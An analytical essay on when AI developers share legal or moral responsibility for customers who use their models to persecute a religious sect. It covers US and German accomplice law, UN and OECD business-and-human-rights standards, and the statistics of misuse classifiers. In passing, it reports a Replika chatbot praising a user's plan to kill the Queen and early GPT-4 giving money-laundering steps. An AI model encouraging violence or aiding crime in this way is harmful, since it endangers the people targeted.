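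The practical loss for victims is large. Few won a final judgment under the Alien Tort Statute, but many more settled for large sums, and White & Case expect that such settlements may decrease. Victims can still sue torturers themselves under the torture statute, and the Sudanese refugees' tort suit does not depend on either statute. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges against companies. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 over its payments in Syria and paid $778 million.

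The majority decided who may create a right to sue, not whether Cisco did anything wrong. It would have dismissed the same claims against a company that had openly wanted Falun Gong members tortured. It acknowledged that suits like this often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", and suggested that the political branches or international bodies might provide redress. The Ninth Circuit also did not find Cisco guilty, because the suit never reached trial.

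## When does a service open to everyone count as aid to wrongdoers?

The developer in variants A and B gives the ministry's clerks only what every other customer gets, whereas Cisco allegedly customised its technology for the Chinese security services. American judges have decided many cases about suppliers that treated all customers alike, though the crimes were usually much less serious than persecution.

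### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

In the late 1930s, prosecutors charged 68 people with conspiring to run 22 illicit stills around Utica, New York. Five of them had only sold sugar, yeast or cans, some of which ended up with the distillers. A witness had heard one dealer refuse credit to a distiller, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." A jury convicted all five dealers, but an appeals court reversed their convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *United States v. Falcone* (1940).

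The decision rested on the lack of proof that the dealers knew the distillers had conspired, meaning that they had agreed to commit a crime. Nobody had charged the dealers with aiding the distilling itself, so the decision did not establish that sellers may supply innocent goods to known criminals.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiracy. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The justices reasoned that some goods are much easier to use for crime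 than others, which makes it easier to prove both that the seller knew of the buyer's plans and that it meant to further them.

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who ran a telephone answering service and admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes. Lauria kept separate records for them and told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." The court accepted that he knew they were using his service for their trade, but it upheld the dismissal of the conspiracy charge because prosecutors also had to show that he intended to further prostitution.

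Direct evidence of that intent could include advice on how to use the service illegally. The judges found such evidence in *People v. Roy*, a companion case in the California Court of Appeal, where the owner of another answering service had talked with an undercover policewoman about handling difficult callers. Without direct evidence, a court could infer intent if the supplier charged criminals inflated prices, sold something with no lawful use, or did far more business with them than lawful demand could explain. Lauria, who had nine or ten prostitutes among his customers, had done none of these things.

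The seriousness of the crime also mattered. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, and the judges thought people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from grave crimes than from petty ones. They suggested that knowledge alone might make someone liable for continuing to take kidnappers' ransom messages at an answering service, or for selling petrol to a customer who was making firebombs. They did not extend this to every felony. But persecution is at least as grave as their examples, so a developer in variant B could not rely much on Lauria's victory.

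### From a burglar's bookkeeper to Twitter

Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, who stole and sold antiques and jewellery. According to Whittemore, Hamilton kept track of the stolen goods in their basement, did secretarial work and accepted cheques from the buyers. In 1980 Welch killed Michael Halberstam during a burglary. Halberstam's widow sued Hamilton, and in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) a federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death, although she was not present at the burglary.

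The court set out three elements of civil aiding and abetting. First, the person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. Second, the defendant must have been generally aware, while helping, of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity. Third, the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. A helper can also be liable for other foreseeable wrongs committed in connection with the one she assisted. For example, a woman who kept a burglar's books was held liable for a killing he committed.

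Six factors help a court decide whether assistance was substantial. In 2016 Congress told judges to use this framework in lawsuits over international terrorism, and in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to social media. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. The table compares Hamilton and those companies with the imagined developer that has discovered what the clerks are doing.

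| Factor | Hamilton | Twitter, Facebook and Google | Developer in variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act assisted | Burglary for profit, which needs sales and accounts | An attack on a nightclub | Detentions, which need lists, translations and written orders |
| Amount of assistance | Records, letters and payments for the whole business | Accounts and recommendations, with no alleged use in planning the attack | Perhaps much of the clerks' drafting and translating |
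| Presence at the time | Absent | Absent | Absent from the arrests |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Partner | Arm's length | Arm's length |
| State of mind | Aware of the illegal business | Aware that the group used the platforms | Aware of what these clerks are doing |
| Duration | Years | Years | As long as it keeps serving them |

The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They accepted that the plaintiffs had met the first two elements, which left the question of whether the companies had knowingly given substantial assistance. The justices said that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one must be offset by strong evidence of the other. Someone who lends robbers his car has helped so much that a court needs only ordinary proof that he knew about the robbery, while a garage that sold them petrol would be liable only if there were strong proof that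 it meant to help.

The companies' connection with the attack was remote. Nobody alleged that the attacker or his group had used the platforms to plan it. The plaintiffs complained mainly that the companies had failed to remove the group's accounts, but the justices found no duty to cut off such customers. Because the connection was remote and the companies had not actively helped, the plaintiffs needed much stronger evidence that the companies wanted the attack to succeed, and they had none. The companies had given the Islamic State no special treatment, and their recommendation algorithms matched any content with any user likely to view it.

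The justices also required a link between the companies' help and the particular attack. If helping the group in general were enough, the companies would be liable for every attack it committed anywhere in the world. A member of the sect could have a stronger case than those plaintiffs if a clerk used the model to write her detention order. The order's text might still be in the account's history, and it would connect the service directly with the wrong done to her.

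### What gunmakers know about their dealers

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. Mexico has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, and its government says as many as 90 per cent of the guns recovered at crime scenes there come from the United States. A US federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, but makes an exception for those that knowingly break gun laws themselves. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

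In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by rogue dealers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for misuse of his goods merely because he knows that some fraction of buyers will misuse them. Mexico had not named the rogue dealers, and because the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, it was unclear whether they knew who those dealers were. The court had "little doubt" that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but described the manufacturers' conduct as indifference rather than assistance.

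That reasoning protects the variant A developer, which knows only that some of its millions of users will do wrong. It also covers many ordinary design decisions. Mexico objected to Colt pistols decorated with Mexican themes, including one with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. The justices answered that such guns might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans as well as to drug cartels. Similarly, a developer that improves its model's command of a minority's language helps both the police who read seized letters and the families who wrote them.

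Kagan's further argument is less convincing. She thought it "far from clear" that selling to a known rogue dealer could ever count as aiding and abetting if the manufacturer sold to everyone on the same terms. Direct Sales, by contrast, had actively encouraged a known lawbreaker's purchases. On this view, the developer in variant B might escape liability simply because it gives the ministry nothing extra.

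Treating all customers alike is good evidence that a seller has no special wish to help criminals, especially when the seller can't tell which customers are criminals. It is much weaker evidence when the seller knows. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said he plans to stab his neighbour can't excuse himself by saying that he sells everyone the same knives. The Court did not need Kagan's remark to decide the case, since Mexico had failed to show that the manufacturers knew who the rogue dealers were. The remark is also in tension with the suggestion in *Lauria* that knowledge alone might be enough for the gravest crimes.

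### Everyday acts in German law

German judges deal with the shopkeeper more directly, though they start from a very broad definition of criminal help. In *3 StR 511/19* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, explained that it covers any act that objectively furthers another person's intentional crime, even if the act did not cause the result, provided the helper acts intentionally. Taken literally, this could cover a baker who sells a burglar breakfast, so the court applies a further test to "neutral" acts, meaning things that people do every day or as part of their jobs.

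The test depends on what the helper knows about the perpetrator's aim. If the perpetrator is acting solely to commit a crime and the helper knows this, the help loses its everyday character, and the judges treat it as siding with the perpetrator. If the helper merely thinks someone might misuse the help, giving it is usually not a crime, unless he recognises a risk so high that he has in effect chosen to support someone plainly inclined to commit the offence.

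In a ruling described by the law firm Heuking (2025), a court confirmed that no professional activity is neutral in itself. The defendant had written opinions declaring certain share deals harmless for tax purposes, based on facts he knew to be false or incomplete. The court treated the opinions as aiding tax evasion.

Even extensive general knowledge of customers' crimes can be insufficient for aiding liability. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz im Cyberbunker Fall* (Safferling, 2023) discusses a group that rented out servers with the promise "stay online policy, no matter what!" The group knew that customers used the servers mainly for crime, particularly drug dealing, but learned of particular offences only afterwards, from abuse reports or investigators. A trial court convicted the defendants of belonging to a criminal organisation. Prosecutors also wanted convictions for aiding the individual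 offences, but the BGH refused because the defendants lacked sufficient intent to assist those offences. A general-purpose developer knows far less about its users' crimes than these defendants did, so it would have a strong defence in variant A.

The case closest to the ministry's paperwork is the BGH's *5 StR 326/23* (2024). The court upheld a former concentration-camp secretary's conviction for aiding murder. She had handled most of the commandant's official correspondence, but nobody could link her to a particular document ordering material for killing with Zyklon B. The judges considered it only a theoretical possibility that she had handled none of the incriminating papers, and held that outwardly neutral office work can be criminal aid.

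But not everyone who works on a repressive order aids whatever follows from it. In *4 StR 453/00* (2001), the BGH held that helping to draft East Germany's border-security orders was not, by itself, aiding the deaths and injuries that mines caused at the border.

The German test concerns what the principal is doing, not everything his employer does, so the developer can't show that the aim isn't solely criminal by pointing out that the ministry also issues passports. A clerk who asks for an order to detain a woman for her faith has no lawful purpose in that task. Once the developer knows this, the German rule gives a better answer than Kagan's remark, because offering the same service to honest customers doesn't make this use of it innocent.

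### Is a model like a telephone line?

The U.S. Supreme Court thought that creating a social media platform was no more culpable than creating email or mobile phones. AI developers would like the same comparison. One early technical obstacle was that language models generally predict new text instead of copying someone else's, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) pointed out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* For example, an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for stealing trade secrets. A telephone line only carries what callers say, so it couldn't have produced that accusation itself.

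Henderson and his co-authors examined false accusations, speech that forms part of a crime, and output that leads to someone's death. They found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for a model's output, partly because American law often requires a guilty state of mind. They opposed both blanket immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage specific safety measures.

More recent work has largely kept the emphasis on intent. A Just Security guide compares FedEx with Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff removed explicit wording from prostitution advertisements and coached customers on getting past its own rules. Three of Backpage's officers were convicted at trial. The guide draws three signs of purposeful help from this contrast: how detailed the help is, whether it mainly benefits criminals, and how far the company has shaped its business around them. It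 concludes that prosecutors will struggle to convict the developer of a general-purpose model that people mostly use lawfully. It also quotes a senior Justice Department official as saying in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime."

The first sign works poorly for models. Backpage's detailed editing showed intent because employees chose to do it. A model can rewrite an advertisement just as thoroughly without anyone at the developer knowing, and it can help with a school essay in as much detail. Detailed output therefore shows how much the service helped the user, but it is little evidence of what the developer wanted.

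An English criminal case shows how a chatbot can contribute to a crime without its developer necessarily knowing of the plan. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. Its replies praised his plan and assured him he could carry it out. Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind it. Krook thinks a human who had written the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement. But that human would have understood Chail's plan, and nothing in Krook's account suggests that anyone at the company had read the conversation.

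In the ministry's case, too, the telephone is a good comparison for what the developer knows in variant A but a poor one for what it supplies. When an official dictates a detention order over the telephone, the company only carries words he has already composed. When a clerk gives a model a name and an accusation, the model writes the order. It does part of the clerk's job, whereas the social media companies' algorithms selected from other people's posts. The developer could reply that those algorithms also did something active and that its model, like them, doesn't distinguish between users, but this doesn't remove the difference in what the model supplies. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, so they can't claim to carry everything as a telephone company does.

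Even telephone companies don't serve every customer unconditionally. In a dispute before the California Public Utilities Commission (1977), a telephone company had cut off an answering service after receiving a judge's finding of probable cause. The owner complained that his business was legitimate and that he had received no notice or hearing. A supplier that waits for a judge doesn't have to decide such disputes itself. But waiting offers the sect very little protection if the only local judges work for the government persecuting it.

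A secretary's work is a better comparison for the developer's help. Hamilton and the camp secretary both did routine clerical work, and neither carried out the killing for which a court held her responsible. Their work counted as aid because the wrongdoers needed it and the women knew enough about what they were assisting. The developer in variant B also has such knowledge. Because its model writes the documents, it can't rely on *Taamneh* as easily as a company that only carries messages.

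## What do human-rights standards for companies demand?

Since the *Cisco* ruling, few foreign victims can get an American court to consider whether a supplier helped their persecutors. Companies also face standards that no court enforces directly. The most widely accepted are the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, produced them over six years as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously.

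The principles create no new legal obligations. They apply to every business, whatever its size or sector, even where a government does not intend to respect human rights itself. The developer therefore can't answer a complaint about the ministry by pointing out that the country's law permits the detentions.

### Three ways to be involved in harm

Principle 13 distinguishes three relations between a company and a human-rights harm. A company causes the harm if its own conduct is enough to produce it, as when a bank refuses to hire women. It contributes if it helps to bring the harm about alongside or through someone else, such as a client. The harm can also be directly linked to the company's products or services through a business relationship, even though the company neither caused nor contributed to it. Conduct includes omissions, and business relationships include those with state bodies.

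What the company should do depends on the relation. Leverage here means its ability to change the conduct of the party doing harm.

| Relation | What the company should do about the harm | Remedy for the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop or prevent it | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| Contributes to it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
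| Is directly linked to it | Use any leverage it has to prevent or reduce it | None required, though it may help |

Under Principle 22, a developer that contributed to a believer's detention owes her a remedy, perhaps an apology or compensation, but a developer that was only directly linked to it does not. Persecutors make their own decisions, so a developer will hardly ever cause persecution by itself, and the dispute will nearly always be about whether it contributed.

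Under Principle 17, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means assessing the harm they might be part of, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and telling others what they did. This due diligence has to cover risks to the people the business affects, unlike due diligence in a corporate takeover, which protects the buyer. A company with too many customers to examine them all may start with the customers and uses that pose the most significant risks.

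### How linkage becomes contribution

Bankers were among the first to dispute the boundary between contributing to harm and being linked to it. In early 2017 the Thun Group, whose members included BNP Paribas, argued that banks generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat employees. On that reading, a bank would generally be only linked to harm that a client caused with a loan.

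In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) replied that the principles gave no basis for this. He described a continuum between linkage and contribution. A company's place on it can depend on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. Suppose a bank makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. Ruggie thought that if the bank neither investigates closely nor imposes strict conditions, it contributes to any harm that follows, even though the loan isn't for a particular prison.

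He also objected that the banks had introduced "proximity", a word that does not appear in the principles, by claiming that general loans put them further from harm than loans for specific projects. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, similarly told the campaign group BankTrack in 2017 that a bank's closeness to the party doing harm may indicate how much leverage it has, but does not by itself set the limits of its responsibility. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't escape these standards just by selling through an integrator.

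OHCHR describes two ways a bank can contribute to harm through a client. A bank incentivises harm if, for example, it advises a client to cut costs on a construction project in ways that make nearby communities much more likely to lose their livelihoods. It facilitates harm if it finances a project that clearly threatens to drive people from their homes, knows or should know of the danger, and does nothing to make the client prevent it. A bank is linked to the harm but does not contribute to it if its client breaks agreed safety standards and endangers workers. But if the bank learns of such an abuse and keeps failing to take reasonable steps, it may eventually be facilitating it.

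Under this approach, two banks could make identical loans to clients who did identical damage, and only the careless bank would have contributed to the harm. That can't be right as an account of causation, since the careful bank's loan financed just as much damage. OHCHR defends the approach by arguing that if the outcome alone decided the matter, a bank would contribute to every harm associated with its loans, however hard it had tried to prevent them. That is a good reason, but the approach still makes "contribution" partly a judgement of fault.

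Human-rights standards also require less fault than a criminal court would. According to the commentary on Principle 17, a company is legally an accomplice only if it acted knowingly. A company that should have known about a harm, but didn't, can therefore count as contributing to it under the UN's advice without being an accomplice.

### The ministry's accounts and its contract

According to OHCHR, providing a service creates a business relationship, but the harm must be linked to the service itself and not merely to the client. In variant A, the model drafts the detention orders, so the persecution is probably linked to the developer's service even though nobody at the company knows about it.

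Whether the developer has also contributed depends on what it should have known. If it screened accounts for signs of persecution and the clerks disguised their work, it has a good case that it was only linked. Its case would be much weaker if newspapers had reported for a year that this ministry used chatbots against the sect and the developer had never checked. The advice needs to be applied with some caution because it was written for corporate and investment banks, and OHCHR set retail banking aside as raising different considerations. Public accounts look more like retail banking.

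Variant C fits the advice better, because the ministry is a known client. A developer that signs knowing of the persecution and takes no precautions is contributing to the harm. The case is harder if the contract forbids using the model against the sect and the developer's managers complain to the ministry twice a year. OHCHR says that a bank which knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent it is in principle only linked to the harm. Would the clause and the complaints be enough for the developer to be treated the same way?

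A bank's pressure on a client building a dam may work because the client can usually build it with less damage. The ministry, however, persecutes the sect on purpose and on government orders, so reasonable steps would have to keep the model out of that work, for instance by blocking the requests or by serving only departments that have no part in it. If the developer can't do this, it contributes for as long as it supplies the ministry, even if the contract forbids that use. Principle 19 covers when to end such a relationship. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, which makes it hard to justify taking that risk for revenue.

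The developer in variant C would also owe the detained believers a remedy. OHCHR expects each contributor to the harm to provide its share of the remedy but gives no formula for calculating that share. It warns against making the one willing company pay for everything, since that would give the others a reason to deny responsibility. The ministry would presumably pay nothing, but the developer should still provide its own share.

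Variant B starts as a case of linkage, like the better version of A. Each month that the developer keeps serving the clerks without acting on what it has found strengthens the case that it is contributing.

### Direct, beneficial and silent complicity

Before 2011, human-rights lawyers often sorted corporate complicity differently, into three kinds. Direct complicity meant knowingly helping someone violate human rights. Beneficial complicity meant profiting from abuses that the company hadn't assisted, as when soldiers break up a protest outside a mine and the mine stays open. Silent complicity meant failing to raise systematic abuses with the authorities.

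The International Commission of Jurists, an association of judges and lawyers, convened an expert panel to work out when companies should face legal responsibility for complicity in gross abuses. The panel's 2008 report looked at whether a company had enabled the abuses, made them worse or made them easier to commit, and whether it knew or should have known that its conduct would do so. The panel also required the company to be close to the perpetrator or the victims, either geographically or through how long, how often and how intensively they dealt with each other. A company's silence could matter if it had so much influence that the perpetrators would take its silence as approval.

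The UN's category of contribution retains the idea of direct complicity, and the advice to banks retains the panel's "should have known" standard. The panel's requirement of closeness no longer limits responsibility. Beneficial complicity now appears only as a point about reputation, in the commentary on Principle 17, which notes that people may perceive a company as complicit if they see it benefit from an abuse. Silent complicity is no longer a separate category, but part of it remains in the rule that omissions count. A developer may contribute to persecution by supplying the ministry and ignoring what it learns, but not merely by failing to condemn persecution it has no connection to.

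### What the UN and the OECD now expect of AI developers

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* reports the project's view that due diligence by developers of advanced foundation models will be an important basis for managing risk across the whole value chain. On this view, developers must do part of that work even when other companies build the products people use.

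The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives much more detail in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance covers companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems, including those that distribute open-source software. The OECD recognises that a developer of general-purpose AI may be linked to harm through thousands of business relationships, and lets the developer deal first with the most severe and likely risks, including foreseeable misuse. One of its examples of a grave harm is an AI system that tracks a target group's movements and daily habits so that someone can act against them.

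The OECD guidance illustrates contribution with an imaginary Company X, which sells an AI system for monitoring workers. A buyer with a record of unlawful union-busting uses the system to find and dismiss employees who seem to be organising. The OECD concludes that Company X contributed to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm, the system lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. In a second version, an academic institution gets the same system for a study of productivity but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. Company X did not contribute to this harm, since neither the stated use nor the customer suggested a high risk.

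A general-purpose model in variant A is closer to the academic case. Variant C is in between, because the customer's record is terrible but the product wasn't designed for surveillance. The example doesn't settle whether a bad customer is enough. Other parts of the guidance suggest that a bad customer should at least make a developer hesitate. They mention collecting information about customers, declining to work with particular users where the risk of misuse is significant, and avoiding or leaving places where human rights cannot be respected.

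In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, criticizes the OECD's guidance for not calling out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI in repressive regimes. The guidance does warn companies against contributing to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest, but the customers in its examples of contribution are a warehouse operator and an academic institution. An example about the police would have helped a developer negotiating with an interior ministry.

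### Does European law reach the customer?

The European Union made some of these expectations binding in its 2024 due diligence directive, but *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cut that law back, and it now covers fewer companies than first planned. According to the European Parliament, it applies to companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to a second category with turnover above €1.5 billion within the Union. Foreign companies fall into the second category, so a large American developer could be covered because of its European sales. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) reports that member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the law into national rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the amendments a "massive rollback" but still considers the law a landmark.

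Even a developer large enough to be covered would probably not have to investigate what the ministry does with its model. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". Downstream, the 2024 definition of that chain includes business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not what customers do with the product. The amendments did not change this.

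One could plausibly argue that a hosted model's answers are part of the developer's own operations, but the argument is untested. For now, the voluntary standards cover much more of customers' conduct than the binding law does.

### Vague standards without a court

Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017) offered concrete definitions of the three relations six years after the UN endorsed the standards. Critics usually complain that nobody can tell what the standards mean, and OHCHR itself admits that contribution may be hard to separate from linkage in practice.

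This matters because a company is usually the first to judge whether it contributed to harm. A bank that denies contributing should cooperate with legitimate complaint procedures, but OHCHR doesn't expect it to provide a remedy until a court or other binding process requires it to. Banks therefore have an interest in denying that they contributed. After receiving the UN's advice, the Thun Group still maintained that contributing to harm through financial services was "rare", according to *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* (Cambridge University Press).

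Enforcement is weak too, and many companies haven't adopted any standard. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines run offices called National Contact Points, which hear complaints about companies and can offer mediation but generally can't order anyone to pay. A March 2026 report described in UN Global Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator* found that nearly 90 per cent of the companies surveyed had not committed to any named framework for governing AI, and only 5 per cent carried out ethical impact assessments. At a B-Tech panel in Geneva, the OECD argued that companies already have the due diligence framework they need and that the problem is inconsistent implementation and enforcement, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026).

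Defenders can reply that the standards guide conduct where courts are closed to victims, as the ministry's own courts are to the sect. A manager can also use the standards before anyone is detained, without waiting for judges to agree on whether an accomplice must want the crime. The commentary on Principle 17 also says that due diligence should help a company facing legal claims show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement, although it won't automatically protect the company from liability.

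The reply is convincing for variant C. A manager who knows that the customer is jailing people for their faith doesn't need a more precise definition of "contribute" to see that she shouldn't sign. The reply is much weaker for variant A, where nearly everything depends on what the developer should have known about millions of strangers, and neither the UN nor the OECD says how thoroughly the developer has to investigate.

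## Is foreseeing misuse the same as knowing who misuses?

A developer with a billion users can be practically certain that some of them are persecuting other people, even if it never learns who they are. This is statistical foreseeability, whereas an identified recipient is a particular customer or account that the developer knows or believes to be doing wrong. Lawmakers tend to treat the two differently. According to the preamble to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, a company hosting other people's content does not have "actual knowledge" of illegal material merely because it knows in general that some users store it there.

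Most people share the intuition that a developer is more to blame when it knows which customer is persecuting people than when it knows only that some customers are, but this is hard to justify. Suppose developer X serves a billion people. A thousand of them use its model for persecution, and each helps to detain ten victims. Developer Y has one such customer and keeps serving him, knowing that he is helping to detain ten victims. Y seems to deserve more blame, even though X's service contributes to 10,000 detentions and Y's to ten, and X can be just as sure as Y that it is helping someone persecute.

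Kenneth Simons, an American legal scholar, examined this puzzle in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A firm that takes on enough large construction projects can be almost certain that some workers will die, but few people would say that it knowingly kills them. Simons broadly defends this reaction and thinks courts should usually not add up many small risks until harm becomes certain. His caution makes sense because, if being certain that some users are persecutors were as blameworthy as knowing that a particular user is one, X could escape blame by splitting itself into a million small companies, each of which would probably have no persecutor among its users.

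### What identification adds

Part of the difference concerns evidence. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a taxi forces Mrs Smith into a parked car at night, and she can see only that it is a taxi. Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis in town and Green Cab runs the rest, so the taxi was probably Red Cab's, but most people think a court should not make Red Cab pay on that basis. They would think differently if a witness reported seeing a red taxi. According to Thomson, this is because the taxi's colour would have caused the witness's report, whereas Red Cab's market share has no such connection with the accident. She calls evidence with the right causal connection "individualized".

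David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a related test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if we would probably lack it were the accusation false. Market shares fail this test because they would have been the same even if the taxi had been green. They also give a practical reason to care about sensitivity. If a court punished everyone in a stadium because most of the crowd had got in without paying, nobody would gain by buying a ticket.

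A developer that closed every account in a persecuting country would have the same problem, because a schoolteacher there would lose access to the model whatever she did with it. But Thomson and Enoch's group were asking when it is fair to hold an accused person liable. Their arguments explain why the developer shouldn't treat each user as a persecutor on the strength of a statistic. They don't show that it may go on helping the users who are persecutors. And while Mrs Smith doesn't know whether Red Cab was responsible, the developer does know that some of its users are persecutors.

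Control explains more of the difference. Y can stop helping by closing one account, and only the persecutor loses the service. If X cannot tell its users apart, it can stop helping only by closing a billion accounts, which would take the model away from 999,999 innocent people for each persecutor.

We can test how much this explains by imagining fewer users. Suppose a developer knows that one of two accounts belongs to a persecutor but can't tell which. Suspending both while it investigates would deprive one innocent user of service for a few days. If the developer keeps serving both instead, it seems nearly as blameworthy as Y. So not knowing which user is the persecutor excuses very little when there are only two suspects, and X is excused because refusal would deprive everyone else of the service. The two developers' attitudes may still differ, because a manager who reads a clerk's prompts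 and leaves the account open has accepted that clerk's project in a way that nobody who approves a product launch has. That probably justifies some extra blame, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason Y looks worse.

If this is right, statistical foresight creates responsibility wherever a developer can reduce the harm without identifying anyone. Developers regularly look for misuse before they know which users will attempt it. Henderson and colleagues describe how OpenAI's safety team found that early versions of GPT-4 would readily give step-by-step instructions for laundering money undetected when asked. A company can fix such a weakness without identifying any money launderers. If a cheap safeguard would stop half of X's thousand persecutors and X leaves it out, X is to blame for its part in about 5,000 detentions.

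### What a flag is worth

Developers of hosted models often use classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse and flag suspicious accounts. How much a flag proves depends on the classifier's accuracy and on how common persecutors are among the accounts it scans.

Suppose that one user in a million is a persecutor, and that the classifier flags 95 per cent of persecutors and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Among a billion users it flags 950 of the 1,000 persecutors. It also flags about a million innocent people, so the chance that a flagged account belongs to a persecutor is only about 0.1 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of persecutors among the accounts, the chance is

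0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*)).

If the developer knows that an account belongs to the ministry, and that a fifth of the ministry's accounts are used against the sect, then *p* is 20 per cent. If the same classifier flags the account, the chance that it is used against the sect is about 99.6 per cent.

| Owner of the account | Chance before scanning | Chance if flagged | Chance if not flagged |
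|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 20 million |
| The ministry | 20% | 99.6% | 1.2% |

An unflagged account at the ministry is about 13 times as likely to belong to a persecutor as a flagged account held by a member of the public. A developer can therefore learn more from knowing who the customer is than from its classifier.

The flag on a public account is individualized evidence in Thomson's sense, because what the user typed caused it. It is also sensitive, because the classifier would probably not have flagged an innocent user. But even after seeing the flag, the developer is almost sure that the user is innocent. The flag is therefore far too weak to give the developer knowledge of misuse, even though it is the right kind of evidence.

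Further checks can help. If a human reviewer made errors at the same rates as the classifier but independently of it, about 47 per cent of the accounts that both flagged would belong to persecutors. In practice their errors would not be independent, because a novelist writing about a secret police force might mislead both for the same reason. Reviewing a million flagged accounts for ten minutes each would also take about 167,000 hours.

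These figures are only illustrative, and real persecutors can disguise their requests. The 20 per cent figure again raises the problem of fairness, because it depends on where a clerk works, not on what the clerk has typed. But it is more defensible than a guess based on language or nationality, because a ministry assigns its staff to such work.

### Between ignorance and knowledge

Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. By this definition, a developer that understands the 99.6 per cent figure would ordinarily know what the account is for. A developer aware of a 47 per cent chance probably would not know, but continuing to serve the account without looking further might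 well be reckless.

Courts usually require knowledge or purpose, not just recklessness, to find someone guilty as an accomplice. Recklessness can be enough when people are accused of committing a crime themselves. Just Security describes two American prosecutions of this kind in which foresight mattered. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to control them, but went on walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, alleging that executives had known of the design flaw and ignored it to save money. The jury acquitted the company.

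Neither Knoller nor Ford could have named the victims in advance, but Knoller knew which two animals were dangerous, while Ford could expect only that some of its cars would catch fire. A developer that identifies a persecutor is more like Knoller, because it knows the source of the danger even if it can't name the victims. The comparison is only suggestive, since Ford could have made every car safer and a single jury's verdict doesn't set a rule.

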